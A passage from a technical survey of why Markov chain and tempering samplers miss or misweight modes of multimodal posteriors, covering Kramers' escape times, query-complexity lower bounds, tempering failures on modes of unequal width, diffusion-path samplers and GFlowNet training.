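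The conductance and spectral gap can be calculated exactly for the two protein stories. Suppose that at each step, a Metropolis chain picks one of the two possible arrows at random and proposes to add it if it is absent or delete it if it is present. If the chain is at "A activates B", it rejects adding the other arrow because that would create a loop. Deleting the existing arrow leads to the unlinked theory, which is about e^20 times less probable, so the chain accepts the deletion with probability e^(−20). The chance of leaving the story at any step is therefore half of e^(−20), or about one in a billion, which is both the conductance and the spectral gap.

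A chain run for a million steps has a 0.1% chance of leaving the mode where it starts. Reaching the other mode takes about 1.9 billion steps on average, because half of the departures lead straight back. The mixing time for a tolerance of 0.01 is about 3.8 billion steps.

More data make crossings rarer. If the biologists measured 200 cells instead of 100 and found the same correlation, the two stories would still be tied, but each would now lead the unlinked theory by a factor of about e^42. The average crossing would take about 7 × 10^18 steps. The extra data would not help decide which story is right, but they would make the chain take billions of times longer to cross from one to the other.

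### The time to climb out of a mode

For a Langevin chain, the corresponding quantity is the average time to get from one peak of the density to another. Physicists studied this time long before statisticians did, as a model of how molecules react. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) describes a particle in a landscape with two wells. Without noise, the particle slides to the bottom of its well and stays there. With weak noise, it escapes after an average time that grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between the wells.

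In one dimension, an exact formula exists. Written in terms of the posterior density, the average time to get from 0 to 10 is

T = ∫ F(z) / p(z) dz, with z running from 0 to 10

where F(z) is the posterior mass to the left of z. Each point on the way contributes the mass behind it divided by the density at it. Almost all of the total comes from the valley, where p is tiny and F is about 0.9, the mass of the mode that the chain is leaving.

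Two approximations turn this into the classical formula. Near the bottom of the valley, at z*, treat U as an upside-down parabola. The integral of 1/p is then √(2π/|U''(z*)|) divided by p(z*). Near the starting peak x*, treat the density as a bell curve, so that its mass is p(x*) √(2π/U''(x*)). Multiplying the two gives

T ≈ 2π / √(U''(x*) |U''(z*)|) × e^(U(z*) − U(x*))

By *Kramers' law*, the expected time to cross between modes grows exponentially with the barrier, which is the logarithm of the ratio of peak density to valley density. The curvatures at the peak and valley affect only the factor multiplying the exponential.

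In the two-mode example, the valley bottom is at 5.23. The barrier height is 12.93 from the main peak and 10.73 from the minor one. The curvature is 1 at each peak and −23.9 at the valley. Kramers' law then gives about 530,000 time units to leave the main mode and 59,000 to return. This nine-to-one ratio is consistent with the chain having to spend nine tenths of its time in the main mode.

Berglund explains that the approximation becomes exact as the noise weakens relative to the barrier. Here its estimates are somewhat low because this valley is wider than the parabola fitted to the valley's lowest point. Evaluating the exact integral numerically gives about 690,000 units to get out and 77,000 to get back.

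Berglund also explains why escape times vary so much from run to run. The chain makes many separate attempts to climb out, each with the same tiny chance of success, so the waiting time is close to exponentially distributed. Suppose an analyst runs four chains of 10,000 time units each, all starting in the main mode. By Kramers' law, the probability that none of them leaves is e^(−40,000/530,000), or 0.93, and with the exact integral it is 0.94. The four chains will therefore nearly always agree on a mean of 0 and a negligible chance that x exceeds 8, and R-hat, a common diagnostic that compares chains, will not detect the problem. If one chain does cross, it will probably stay across for the rest of its run, and the pooled draws could give the minor mode any share up to a quarter, depending on when the chain crossed.

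The exact escape times also give a relaxation time of about 69,000 units. A single chain would need to run for about 120 million units to estimate the minor mode's 10% share with a standard error of one percentage point, because the estimate becomes accurate only after many crossings between the modes.

With steps of 0.1 units, even that takes only 1.2 billion evaluations of a simple formula, which a computer can manage. Higher barriers make the simulation infeasible because the escape time grows exponentially with barrier height. If the minor mode were at 5 instead of 10, the barrier would be 3.6 and Kramers' law would give an escape time of roughly 110 units. At 20, the barrier would be 50.4 and the escape time about 5 × 10^21 units.

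In several dimensions, the barrier is measured at the lowest pass between the modes, and the escape time also depends on how wide that pass is. The many-dimensional version of the formula was first fully proved in 2004. It shows that if the pass is half as wide as the starting mode in each of twenty directions, the escape time is multiplied by 2^20, or about a million, for the same barrier height. Yao and colleagues call this kind of obstacle an entropic barrier and say it is common in hierarchical models. Raising the temperature, the usual way to flatten a barrier, does not widen a narrow pass.

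### Running many chains at once

Starting many chains in different places helps find modes, since a chain that starts near 10 will sample the minor mode immediately. But if none of the chains crosses between modes, the share of chains in each mode depends on where the analyst started them and doesn't estimate the mode's posterior mass.

Roughly speaking, each chain settles in the mode whose basin of attraction it starts in. In the two-mode example, the basins meet at 5.23. If the starting points are spread evenly between −5 and 15, about 49% of the chains will end up near 10. Pooling all the chains with equal weights puts the chance that x exceeds 8 at 48%, when the true figure is 9.8%. Starting points drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 would put 30% of the chains near 10, and starting points close to 0 would put none there. Adding more chains reduces the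 random variation in these estimates but does not correct them.

Using real sampling software, Yao and colleagues drew 30 data points from their two-to-one mixture of bell curves at 5 and −5, and this time fitted a two-curve model with the proportions fixed at their correct values and the centres unknown. The posterior has one mode with the centres the right way round and another with them swapped. If the points split twenty to ten, the swapped mode has about 2^10, or 1,024, times less mass. Yet four of their eight chains ended up there. Weighting the chains equally would give the swapped mode half of the draws instead of about a tenth of one percent.

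One proposal is to weight the chains by how well they predict, a method called *stacking*. It leaves out each data point in turn, scores how well a weighted combination of chains predicts it, and picks the weights with the best total score. The result doesn't depend on how many chains landed in each mode, as long as at least one chain found each mode that matters. When the model is wrong, stacking can even predict better than the exact posterior. One test used 100 points drawn from two heavy-tailed distributions with equal probability, and a model that allows only one. The exact posterior put almost all of its mass on one centre, while stacking gave that centre a weight of 0.52, close to the true proportion.

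But Yao and colleagues state that stacking weights are not posterior masses, even with unlimited data. This is a serious limitation for rival explanations. The two protein explanations predict undisturbed cells equally well, so the score cannot separate them. The weights would then come from the method's tie-breaking prior, which depends on each chain's effective number of independent draws, not on how probable its explanation is.

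Parallel runs also cannot show that every mode has been found. If a mode's basin takes up 1% of the starting region, a hundred random starts will all miss it about 37% of the time. Basins can be far smaller in high dimensions. If a basin spans half of the starting region in each of twenty directions, only about one random start in a million will fall inside it. Yao and colleagues say that another mode may remain overlooked after any number of runs.

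### What the slope reveals about a distant mode

A stuck chain might still seem to hold some information about what it has missed. After all, the gradient of ln p, which machine-learning researchers call the *score*, comes from the complete posterior and not just from the local mode. In the two-mode example, the score is

s(x) = −x + 10 w(x)

where w(x) is the probability that a draw at x came from the minor curve. At x = 1, with the minor curve holding 10% of the mass, w is around 5 × 10^(−19). If the two curves had equal weights instead, w would be nine times larger, and the score would differ by about 4 × 10^(−17). A computer working in standard double precision rounds both scores to exactly −1.

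The two scores differ near the valley, where a draw could have come from either curve, but the posterior has hardly any mass there. Averaged over draws from the original density, the squared difference between the two scores is about 9 × 10^(−6), even though one density puts five times as much mass on the minor mode as the other. A Langevin chain started at 0 would therefore behave almost identically on both densities until it came close to crossing.

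Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that any sampler relying only on the target's score will behave almost identically on mixtures with very different weights. They also show that when random noise blurs the density, the modes move closer together and begin to overlap, and the score then changes noticeably with the weights.

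In the two-mode example, shrinking every draw to a fifth of its value and adding independent noise of variance 0.96 moves the centres of the two bell curves to 0 and 2. Their variances are still 1 and their weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. At x = 1, the score is now −0.8 with these weights and 0 with equal weights, a difference of 0.8, compared with 4 × 10^(−17) before the draws were shrunk and the noise added.

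Dennehy and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the noise level and the mixture, the best estimator using noisy observations of the blurred score has at most half the worst-case squared error of the best estimator using the original score. The calculation above suggests that the practical gap can be much bigger. However, the blurred score at a point is an average over the whole posterior. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn it from examples that already include the modes. With only an unnormalised density, there are no such examples, so the blurred score is as hard to obtain as the missing draws.

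Density values are more informative than slopes here. If a Metropolis chain evaluated p at 10, the result would show that the peak there is one ninth as high as the peak at 0. But nothing directs the chain to evaluate p there.

### Theories joined by small edits

Bottlenecks also arise when a chain explores discrete theories, such as causal graphs or computer programs, by making one small edit at a time. Two good theories may differ in several places, and changing only some of them often gives a theory that fits worse than either. The barrier is the negative log probability of the least probable intermediate theory on the best available route.

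A lattice of magnetic spins gives an idea of the scale. Guo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler*, use a 24-by-24 grid of sites, each pointing up or down, with neighbours that prefer to agree. At the low temperature they chose, almost all of the probability is on grids that are mostly up or mostly down, in equal shares. Each pair of neighbours that disagree multiplies the probability by e^(−1.2). A chain that flips one site at a time must pass through a grid with exactly half of the sites up, and any such grid has at least 24 disagreeing pairs. It is therefore at least 3 trillion times less probable than a grid in full agreement. (There are many half-and-half grids, which helps the chain somewhat, but not nearly enough.)

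A move that flips every site at once would cross between the modes immediately, because it leaves the number of disagreeing pairs unchanged. In the protein example, reversing an arrow in one move also crosses between modes. In the three-variable example, single reversals lead from the chain to the fork and then to the reversed chain without loss of fit. These moves work because someone noticed a symmetry and built it into the sampler.

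Rival scientific explanations are seldom related by a symmetry that a sampler could use to jump between them. An edit that turned one explanation into a very different one in a single step would have to contain most of the second explanation already. Large random edits don't solve this, because they almost always land on improbable explanations, just as blind jumps in ten dimensions land on improbable points. Yao and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to capture every region of a posterior when the number of discrete combinations becomes very large.

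### Limits that apply to every algorithm

So far, the difficulty might seem to lie in the particular chains. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, prove that it does not. They consider any algorithm that learns about a density in d dimensions only by asking for the values of its logarithm (up to a constant) and its gradient at points of its choice. They assume that the average squared distance of a draw from the origin is at most M, and that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The algorithm must produce draws within total variation distance ε of the target for every density that meets these conditions. It then needs at least

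(LM / (dε))^(Ω(d))

queries, where Ω(d) means at least some constant times d. The ratio LM/d equals 1 for a single round bell curve and grows as the density becomes more spread out relative to its sharpest features.

For their proof, He and Zhang construct a distribution with a hidden mode. They start from a bell curve and add a faint, flat ring at a distance from the centre. They then pick one small ball on the ring and raise the density inside it until it holds about 9ε of extra mass. The unnormalised density outside the ball doesn't change, so an algorithm that has not queried a point inside the ball has no evidence that it exists. The ball can't be too small, because the density would have to rise too steeply, and the ring can't be too far out, because the extra mass would break the limit on M. Even so, the number of non-overlapping balls that fit on the ring grows exponentially with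 d. An algorithm that makes fewer queries than a small fraction of this number will probably miss the ball with the extra mass.

With ε = 0.01 and LM/d = 10, the hidden ball holds about 9% of the mass, similar to the minor mode in the two-mode example. The explicit bound is then only 43 queries in 10 dimensions, but about 10^17 in 50 dimensions and about 10^35 in 100.

He and Zhang also give an algorithm whose required computation has the same form, so the bound is tight except for the constant in the exponent. The algorithm divides a large ball into small cubes, evaluates the density in each one, fills in the deepest valleys, and runs a Langevin chain on the result. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than an exhaustive search. Finding the single most probable point can be even harder, because a very narrow peak may be the highest and yet hold almost no mass. An optimiser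 has to find such a peak, while a sampler can safely ignore it.

This result covers the worst case for algorithms that treat the density as a black box, so it does not imply that any particular posterior is hard to sample. A researcher who wrote down the prior and the likelihood usually knows much more than their values at a list of points, and some kinds of extra knowledge greatly reduce the number of queries needed. He and Zhang cite algorithms that need only polynomially many queries for mixtures of bell curves with certain shapes. They also discuss a 2024 algorithm by Huang and colleagues whose number of queries grows much more slowly than exponentially in d, provided that the density and every blurred version of it are smooth. He and Zhang show that this condition is strictly stronger than smoothness of the density alone by constructing smooth densities that become arbitrarily sharp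 in places as noise blurs them. The condition is also hard to check, since computing a blurred density requires an average over the posterior.

Knowing where the modes are helps a chain cross between them most. If a Metropolis chain on the two-mode example proposes to add or subtract exactly 10 at one step in ten, it accepts a jump from the main mode to the minor mode with probability 1/9, so the crossing takes about 180 steps on average. Adding dimensions doesn't slow this down if the two modes have the same shape. If their shapes differ, the chain also needs their widths. In 100 dimensions, with two equally weighted modes and one of them 1.5 times as wide in every direction, a plain shift from the narrow mode to the wide one is typically accepted about three times in a million. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that variants of tempering that preserve the weights of the modes require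 the location and scale of every mode.

Such jumps correct the weights of known modes, but they cannot help with a mode that nobody has found.

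## Tempering and annealing

Tempering flattens the posterior until ordinary local moves can cross the low-probability regions between modes, then works back to the original posterior while correcting for the distortion. It doesn't require knowing where the modes are.

### Flattening the density

The *tempered density* raises p to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales the result:

p_β(x) = p(x)^β / Z_β

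Here Z_β is the integral of p(x)^β over all x. The power β is the *inverse temperature*, a term from physics. At β = 1 the density is the posterior itself, and as β falls towards 0 the density becomes flatter, or "hotter".

A barrier is the logarithm of a density ratio, so tempering multiplies its height by β. In the two-mode example, the barrier out of the main mode falls from 12.9 at β = 1 to about 1.3 at β = 0.1. A Langevin chain takes about 140 time units to get from 0 to 10 on the flattened density, compared with 690,000 on the original. The ratio of the peak heights shrinks from 9 to 9^0.1, or about 1.25. Both modes widen by the same factor, so their weights also go from 9:1 to roughly 1.25:1.

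Draws from the flattened density visit both modes, but they follow the wrong distribution. About 35% of them exceed 8, while the true probability that x exceeds 8 is 9.8%. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they use these draws to sample from the correct distribution.

### Chains that change temperature

*Simulated tempering* uses one chain that moves up and down a ladder of inverse temperatures β_1 < β_2 < ... < β_L = 1. Its state is a point x and a level k, and it repeats these steps:

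1. Move x with a few local steps that suit the density at level k, such as Langevin steps with the slope multiplied by β_k.
2. Pick a neighbouring level k', either one up or one down, and keep x where it is.
3. Move to level k' with probability min(1, [p(x)^β_k' / Ẑ_k'] / [p(x)^β_k / Ẑ_k]), where each Ẑ is an estimate of that level's constant.
4. Record x as a draw only when the chain is at level L.

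If the estimated constants are exact, the chain spends equal time at every level in the long run. Errors in the constants change how the time is divided, but the draws recorded at β = 1 still follow the posterior as long as the local moves are exact. Large errors, however, can make the method useless. For a spherical Gaussian in 20 dimensions, scaled to a peak height of 1, Z is 10^10 times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1, so a chain that ignored the constants would almost never reach β = 1.

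Ge, Lee and Risteski (2018), in *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II*, estimate the normalizing constants Z_k one level at a time. They run the chain on the first k levels, collect draws at level k, and average p(x)^(β_{k+1} − β_k) over them. This average estimates Z_{k+1}/Z_k, which lets them add the next level and repeat.

*Parallel tempering* avoids the constants by running one chain at every level simultaneously. After each chain has made some local moves, the algorithm picks two neighbouring levels a and b, whose chains are at x_a and x_b, and swaps the two points with probability

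min(1, [p(x_b) / p(x_a)]^(β_a − β_b))

The constants cancel because each one appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Suppose the cold chain, at β = 1, is at 0 and a hot chain, at β = 0.1, is at 10. The algorithm accepts the swap with probability (1/9)^0.9, or 14%. If it does, the cold chain continues from the minor mode without having crossed the barrier itself. The swap rule satisfies detailed balance for all the chains jointly, so the cold chain's long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

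Two levels are enough for this example but not in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a typical cold draw is about 4.5 units from the centre of a standard bell curve, and a typical draw at β = 0.1 is about 14 units away. A swap between them would be accepted with probability around e^(−81). The ladder therefore needs many intermediate levels so that neighbouring densities overlap. Ge and colleagues use a number of levels roughly proportional to the dimension.

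### Weighted populations

*Annealed importance sampling*, which Neal published in 2001, starts with a population of hot draws, usually called particles, and cools them in a single pass. Each particle starts with weight 1 and goes through these steps at every level:

1. Multiply its weight by p(x)^(β_{k+1} − β_k), evaluated at its current position.
2. Move it with a few steps of a chain that leaves the density at level k + 1 unchanged.

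At β = 1, the analyst averages over the particles in proportion to their weights. In the two-mode example, if the particles start at β = 0.1 and none crosses the valley while cooling, there are about 1.25 particles near 0 for every one near 10. Those near 0 gain on average 9^0.9, or 7.2, times as much weight, so the weighted ratio is 1.25 × 7.2 = 9, which is correct.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the ratio between the first and last normalizing constants if the initial draws follow the hot density and each move leaves the density at its level unchanged. This holds even when the chain takes too few steps to mix at any level, but poor mixing makes the weights uneven, so a few particles dominate the averages.

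*Sequential Monte Carlo* adds *resampling* to this procedure. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm draws a new population from the old one, with probability proportional to weight, and resets the weights to be equal. The estimate of the constants stays unbiased, and the algorithm no longer spends computing time on particles with negligible weight. But resampling may remove the last particle in a mode that has low weight halfway through the cooling and would have mattered at β = 1. Once the barriers have risen, local moves are unlikely to find that mode again.

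All of these methods are exact in the limit of infinite running time or population size. Short of that limit they can be badly wrong, as an ordinary Markov chain can, and how long they take to become accurate depends on the shapes of the modes.

### A guarantee for modes of equal shape

Ge and colleagues proved that simulated tempering works efficiently when the posterior is a mixture of shifted copies of one single-peaked shape, such as bell curves of equal width. The algorithm can evaluate the density (up to a constant) and its gradient, but it isn't given the components' centres or weights. The time it needs to bring its draws within total variation distance ε of the posterior grows only polynomially with the dimension d, 1/ε, the distance of the farthest centre from the origin, and 1/w, where w is the smallest component weight.

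The proof treats the chain's movement within components and between them separately. Within one component, a Langevin chain mixes quickly at every temperature because there is only one peak. At the hottest level, the components are so wide that they overlap almost completely, so the chain passes freely from one to another. Neighbouring levels also overlap, so the chain can move up from any component to the hottest level, cross there and come down into any other. A tempered mixture is not quite a mixture of tempered components, but the two densities differ by a factor of at most 1/w.

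Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of steps grows like d^9 / (ε² w^6), including the work of estimating the constants. This growth is polynomial, not exponential, but doubling the dimension d still multiplies the bound by 512, and halving the smallest weight w multiplies it by 64. Ge and colleagues did not try to make every factor as small as possible, and the algorithm may need far fewer steps in practice.

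This is compatible with He and Zhang's exponential lower bound, because all the components here are equally wide, whereas their extra mode is confined to a small ball. Ge and colleagues also allow the log density to differ from such a mixture by up to Δ everywhere, which increases the running time by a factor polynomial in e^Δ. But they show that if two components differ in variance by even a constant factor, no algorithm that relies on density values and gradients can achieve the same robust guarantee in polynomial time, mainly because the components are hard to find.

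### How heat hides a narrow mode

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, had already proved that tempering can fail when the modes have different widths. Take two well-separated bell curves in d dimensions with equal weights, one with standard deviation σ_1 and a narrower one with standard deviation σ_2. Raising a bell curve with standard deviation σ to the power β leaves a total mass proportional to σ^(d(1−β)), so

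(mass of narrow mode) / (mass of wide mode) ≈ (σ_2 / σ_1)^(d(1−β))

In 20 dimensions, with one mode half as wide as the other, this ratio is 2^(−18) at β = 0.1. The narrow mode then holds about 4 parts per million of the tempered distribution's mass, although it holds half of the posterior mass.

The reason is that the wide mode has 2^20 (about a million) times the volume of the narrow one, while the narrow one is higher by the same factor, so the two have equal mass. Tempering to β = 0.1 reduces the height ratio to 4 but leaves the volume ratio unchanged.

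Cooling restores the narrow mode's share, but it also restores the barrier:

| β | Narrow mode's share of the mass | Barrier, compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 10% |

At temperatures where the chain can cross the barrier easily, it has almost no chance of landing in the narrow mode. By the time cooling has given the narrow mode even 3% of the mass, the barrier is back to three quarters of its full height. The chain therefore loses the mode at high temperatures and has to find it again during cooling, when crossing is difficult.

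Woodard and colleagues define a mode's *persistence* at β as its share at β divided by its share at β = 1, capped at 1. They prove that simulated and parallel tempering both mix slowly if a region is hard to enter and leave at low temperatures and has tiny persistence over a range of higher temperatures. For a mixture of bell curves of unequal width, the time needed grows exponentially with the dimension, regardless of the number and choice of temperatures. The proof uses a slightly trimmed version of the mixture. In 100 dimensions with the same unequal widths, the narrow mode's share is about 10^(−15) at β = 0.5.

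A tempering run can miss a mode and still look normal. Even if every chain is in the wide mode, the swaps can have a high acceptance rate and the hottest chain can mix rapidly over its own density. Practitioners commonly take both as signs of good mixing.

Annealed importance sampling has the same problem, despite its unbiasedness. Suppose that 10,000 particles start at β = 0.1 in the 20-dimensional example and none crosses between modes during cooling. About 96% of such runs will have no particle in the narrow mode and will estimate its share as zero. The other 4% will usually have one particle there, with a weight around 260,000 times that of a typical particle in the wide mode, which gives the narrow mode about 96% of the total weight. The unnormalised weights can therefore be correct on average over many runs while nearly every individual run is badly wrong.

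Discrete spaces have narrow modes too. Woodard and colleagues analyse the Potts model, in which each site takes one of several colours and sites of the same colour attract each other. With three or more colours and strong enough attraction, one colour can dominate. At a critical strength, this is as probable as the colours being mixed. There are far more mixed arrangements than arrangements with one dominant colour, so raising the temperature makes the one-colour region exponentially improbable. This explains why tempering mixes slowly on this model, which Bhatnagar and Randall proved in 2004.

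A similar imbalance can occur among scientific explanations. A precise explanation may have only a few variants that fit the data well, while a vague rival has a huge number that each fit moderately well. Even if the two have equal total posterior weight, a hot chain will spend nearly all its time among the variants of the vague one. If the precise explanation predicts harm, tempering can cause the sampler to miss that explanation even though it holds half of the posterior.

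In an older, more optimistic result, the time needed to move through the temperatures grows only linearly with the dimension. *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (2018) points out that this result assumes instant mixing at every temperature, which is almost certainly false in real applications. The paper modifies the tempered densities so that each mode keeps its weight. Like the jumps described earlier, this works only for modes that a search has already found.

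### Annealing a variational fit

Variational fitting can also start at a high temperature. The optimiser minimises the reverse KL divergence from p_β instead of from the posterior, and β rises to 1 during training. The flatter target keeps the fitted density wide at first, which gives its components time to move apart.

Fogliani and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for a mixture of two bell curves fitted to another such mixture. For the 512-dimensional example described earlier, with R = 3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they used the schedule

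β(t) = min(β_i^(1 − t/t_0), 1)

which starts at β_i and reaches 1 at time t_0, multiplying β by the same factor in each unit of time. With 1/β_i = 10R² = 90 and t_0 = 25, in the time units of gradient flow, the two curves found different modes.

Heat changes the balance between two forces. While β is well below 1/R², the reward for spreading out dominates, and it pushes the two fitted centres to opposite sides of the origin. Any slight alignment with the line through the target's modes then grows, with one centre moving towards each mode. Once β is well above 1/R², the repulsion between the centres all but vanishes, and each centre heads for a mode according to which side of a boundary it is on. The boundary is not in the middle, because the heavier mode attracts centres from further away. If w is the weight of the heavier mode, the boundary is at an alignment of −ε, where

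ε = ln(w / (1 − w)) / (2R²)

In this example ε is 0.077, while the alignment of a random starting centre is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044. Without annealing, each centre has about a 4% chance of starting on the minor mode's side, so both centres go to the main mode about 92% of the time.

The annealing has to last long enough for the alignments to grow past this boundary. Fogliani and colleagues derive an estimate of the probability of collapse, which simplifies to

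P(collapse) = erf(ε √d e^(−I))

I = √(2/π) × (√(1 − κ) / κ) × (√α − √(R² β_i))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows, and κ = ln(1/β_i) / t_0 is the annealing rate. The constant α marks where the hot phase ends, and a value of about 0.85 agreed well with their experiments. The formula assumes that κ is less than 1, so that the fitted widths can keep up with the temperature. For the 512-dimensional example, it gives:

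| Starting temperature 1/β_i | Annealing time t_0 | Estimated probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 46% |
| 90 | 25 | 17% |
| 9,000 | 25 | 40% |
| 90 | 50 | 1% |

If the starting temperature is too low, the hot phase ends too soon. A very high starting temperature is also harmful if the total time is fixed, because the centres separate slowly at extreme temperatures and the schedule then passes through the useful ones too quickly. When R is unknown, as it usually is, Fogliani and colleagues recommend increasing the starting temperature and the annealing time together so that the rate does not rise.

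They saw the same trade-off with a type of normalizing flow in 128 dimensions, with 200 runs per combination of settings, and on a target with five modes. This suggests that the mechanism does not depend on fitting two curves to two curves. But in the main analysis both fitted weights stay at 0.5, so even a successful fit gives the minor mode half of the draws when it should get a fifth. By the measure used earlier, the missing mass is 0.3, all of it due to misallocation. They report that training the weights does not change how collapse depends on the schedule.

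The modes of these targets also have equal widths. An annealed fit is fitted to p_β, so it should be vulnerable to the problem Woodard and colleagues identified. In the 20-dimensional example with unequal widths, leaving out the narrow mode at β = 0.1 raises reverse KL by only about 0.000004 nats, so the objective barely penalises the omission.

### Blurring instead of flattening

The powers p^β form what researchers call the *geometric path* between a flat density and the posterior. Another route is the *diffusion path*, which shrinks every draw and adds noise:

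X_t = e^(−t/2) X + √(1 − e^(−t)) Z

where X is a draw from the posterior and Z is standard Gaussian noise. At t = 0 this is the posterior, and for large t it is close to a single bell curve. The noise blurs the modes together without moving probability from one to another. In the 20-dimensional example, the narrow mode therefore has half of the mass at every noise level.

Chen and colleagues use this path to build a Markov chain. From its current point, the chain adds noise until the modes overlap and then runs the noising process in reverse to return to the posterior. If the reverse process were exact, the chain's long-run distribution would be the posterior and it would mix quickly. For a mixture of well-behaved components, they prove that its spectral gap is at least

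exp(−a W² / (4(1 − a))) × (1 − a) / (1 − a + a C)

with a = e^(−t). W is the largest distance between two components (for equal shapes, the distance between their centres), and C measures how slowly a local chain mixes within a component, which for a standard bell curve is 1. In the two-mode example, shrinking draws to a fifth of their value makes a = 0.04, and the bound on the gap is 0.34. The chain would forget its starting mode within a few steps. The bound does not depend on the weights of the modes, and for bell curves of unequal width the gap need not shrink as the dimension grows.

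However, the reverse process needs the blurred score at every noise level, which is hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it, then apply a Metropolis test to the whole trajectory, out and back. The posterior therefore remains the chain's exact long-run distribution however inaccurate the network is, though a bad approximation makes the test reject more proposals.

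One test of MAD-Path used two equally weighted bell curves in 20 dimensions, with variances of 0.5 and 0.2. Annealed importance sampling with 10,000 particles had an effective sample size of 17, meaning the particles were equivalent to only 17 equally weighted draws. Sequential Monte Carlo increased the effective sample size but still got the modes' weights wrong. Ordinary parallel tempering stayed in the wider mode. A newer version with a fixed pattern of swaps moved between the modes but gave too much weight to the narrow one, because the cold chain rarely accepted a swap out of that much higher peak. The diffusion sampler without the Metropolis test gave the narrow mode too little weight. Only MAD-Path recovered the target accurately, and it used fewer evaluations of the target's gradient than the tempering methods.

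A second test used 13 equally weighted, skewed modes in 20 dimensions. Chen and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the estimated and true mode weights, which equals the missing mass M. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Method | Missing mass | Recovered all 13 modes |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-Path | 0.08 | yes |
| Parallel tempering, fixed swap pattern | 0.12 | yes |
| Diffusion sampler without the Metropolis test | 0.21 | yes |
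| Ordinary parallel tempering | 0.34 | no |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.52 | no |
| Annealed importance sampling | 0.79 | no |
| Tempered transitions | 0.92 | no |

*Tempered transitions* heat a single point, cool it again, and then accept or reject the result. Their score of 0.92 is what a sampler gets if it never leaves one of the 13 modes (12/13 ≈ 0.92).

These comparisons give MAD-Path an important advantage. Before training, Chen and colleagues locate the dominant modes and build a mixture of bell curves around them, because training otherwise tends to drop modes. The tempering methods started from a plain bell curve and had to find the modes themselves. The results therefore show that MAD-Path is very good at weighting modes that an earlier search has found. If the search misses a mode, the Metropolis test still guarantees the right distribution in the long run, but the chain may almost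 never propose a move to that mode.

Learning the scores from samples of the target can also produce incorrect mode weights. Dennehy and colleagues found that some noise schedules make the training loss less sensitive to these weights, so the trained model gives some modes too much weight.

It is also possible to estimate the scores without a network. Young, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the fact that the score at a noisy point x depends on the average of the clean draws that could have produced it. With the shrink-and-noise formula above, this relation is

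score(x) = (√a E[X | x] − x) / (1 − a)

Some diffusion-based samplers keep a population of particles that represents clean draws for the current noisy point. As the noise decreases, sequential Monte Carlo moves the particles locally and reweights them, and their weighted average gives the next score.

In the two-mode example with a = 0.04, a noisy point at 1 lies halfway between the blurred modes, so there is a 90% chance that it came from the mode at 0 and a 10% chance that it came from the one at 10. The average clean draw is 1.16, which gives the correct score of −0.8. If all the particles are near 0, their average is 0.2 and the estimated score is −1, which is the score of a posterior with no second mode. The path preserves the weights of both modes, but the estimate includes only the modes that the particles have reached.

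Young and colleagues got good results on several benchmarks. On a mixture of 40 bell curves in 50 dimensions, the average distance between the sampler's draws and true draws was 27 to 29 for their variants, compared with 42 for parallel tempering and 112 for sequential Monte Carlo on the geometric path. An earlier diffusion-based method reached 28. They held the total number of density evaluations constant across these methods, and their method could run far more of them in parallel. This distance combines errors in the positions and weights of the draws, so it doesn't measure mode weights separately.

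Young and colleagues also tested the method on a five-dimensional target with two modes of unequal weight, starting every particle in the lighter mode. One variant, which repeatedly lets the noisy points settle at each noise level, recovered the heavier mode's weight when the modes were moderately far apart. When the modes were further apart, this variant also failed, and every draw ended up in the lighter mode. They attribute this to the particles' local moves and suggest adding tempering as a next step.

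## How trained samplers can find modes they have not sampled

A Markov chain or a tempered population leaves only a list of draws, but a trained sampler leaves a neural network that can quickly produce new ones. If the network learned regularities in the posterior during training, it could propose theories in regions where there are no draws yet. How well this works depends mostly on where the training draws come from.

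### Building a theory one step at a time

A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) builds a theory through a sequence of small choices. To build a causal graph, it starts with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. A neural network, the *forward policy* P_F, gives the probability of each choice. A *trajectory* τ is one complete sequence of choices, and P_F(τ) is the product of their probabilities. The GFlowNet should finish at each theory x with probability proportional to its *reward* R(x). When the target is a posterior, R(x) is the prior times the likelihood.

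Several trajectories can lead to the same theory. The fork in which X2 causes both X1 and X3 has two arrows, and the network can add them in either order. A graph with ten arrows has 3,628,800 orders, so adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical. The usual training objective, *trajectory balance*, avoids the sum with a *backward policy* P_B, which takes a finished theory apart step by step. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, give the loss for a trajectory that ends at x as

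L(τ) = ( ln [ Z_θ P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ | x)) ] )²

where Z_θ is a trainable estimate of the constant Z. The backward policy can be a fixed rule, such as removing arrows in random order, which gives each of the two routes to the fork a probability of one half.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the sampler is exact, because P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x) / Z_θ for every τ. The backward probabilities for each theory sum to 1, so summing both sides over all trajectories gives 1 = Z / Z_θ, where Z is the total reward. Z_θ therefore equals Z. Summing only over the trajectories that end at x then shows that the sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z, its posterior probability.

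### A loss measured only where draws land

Training computes the loss only on the trajectories it draws, so a mode that none of them reaches adds nothing to the loss.

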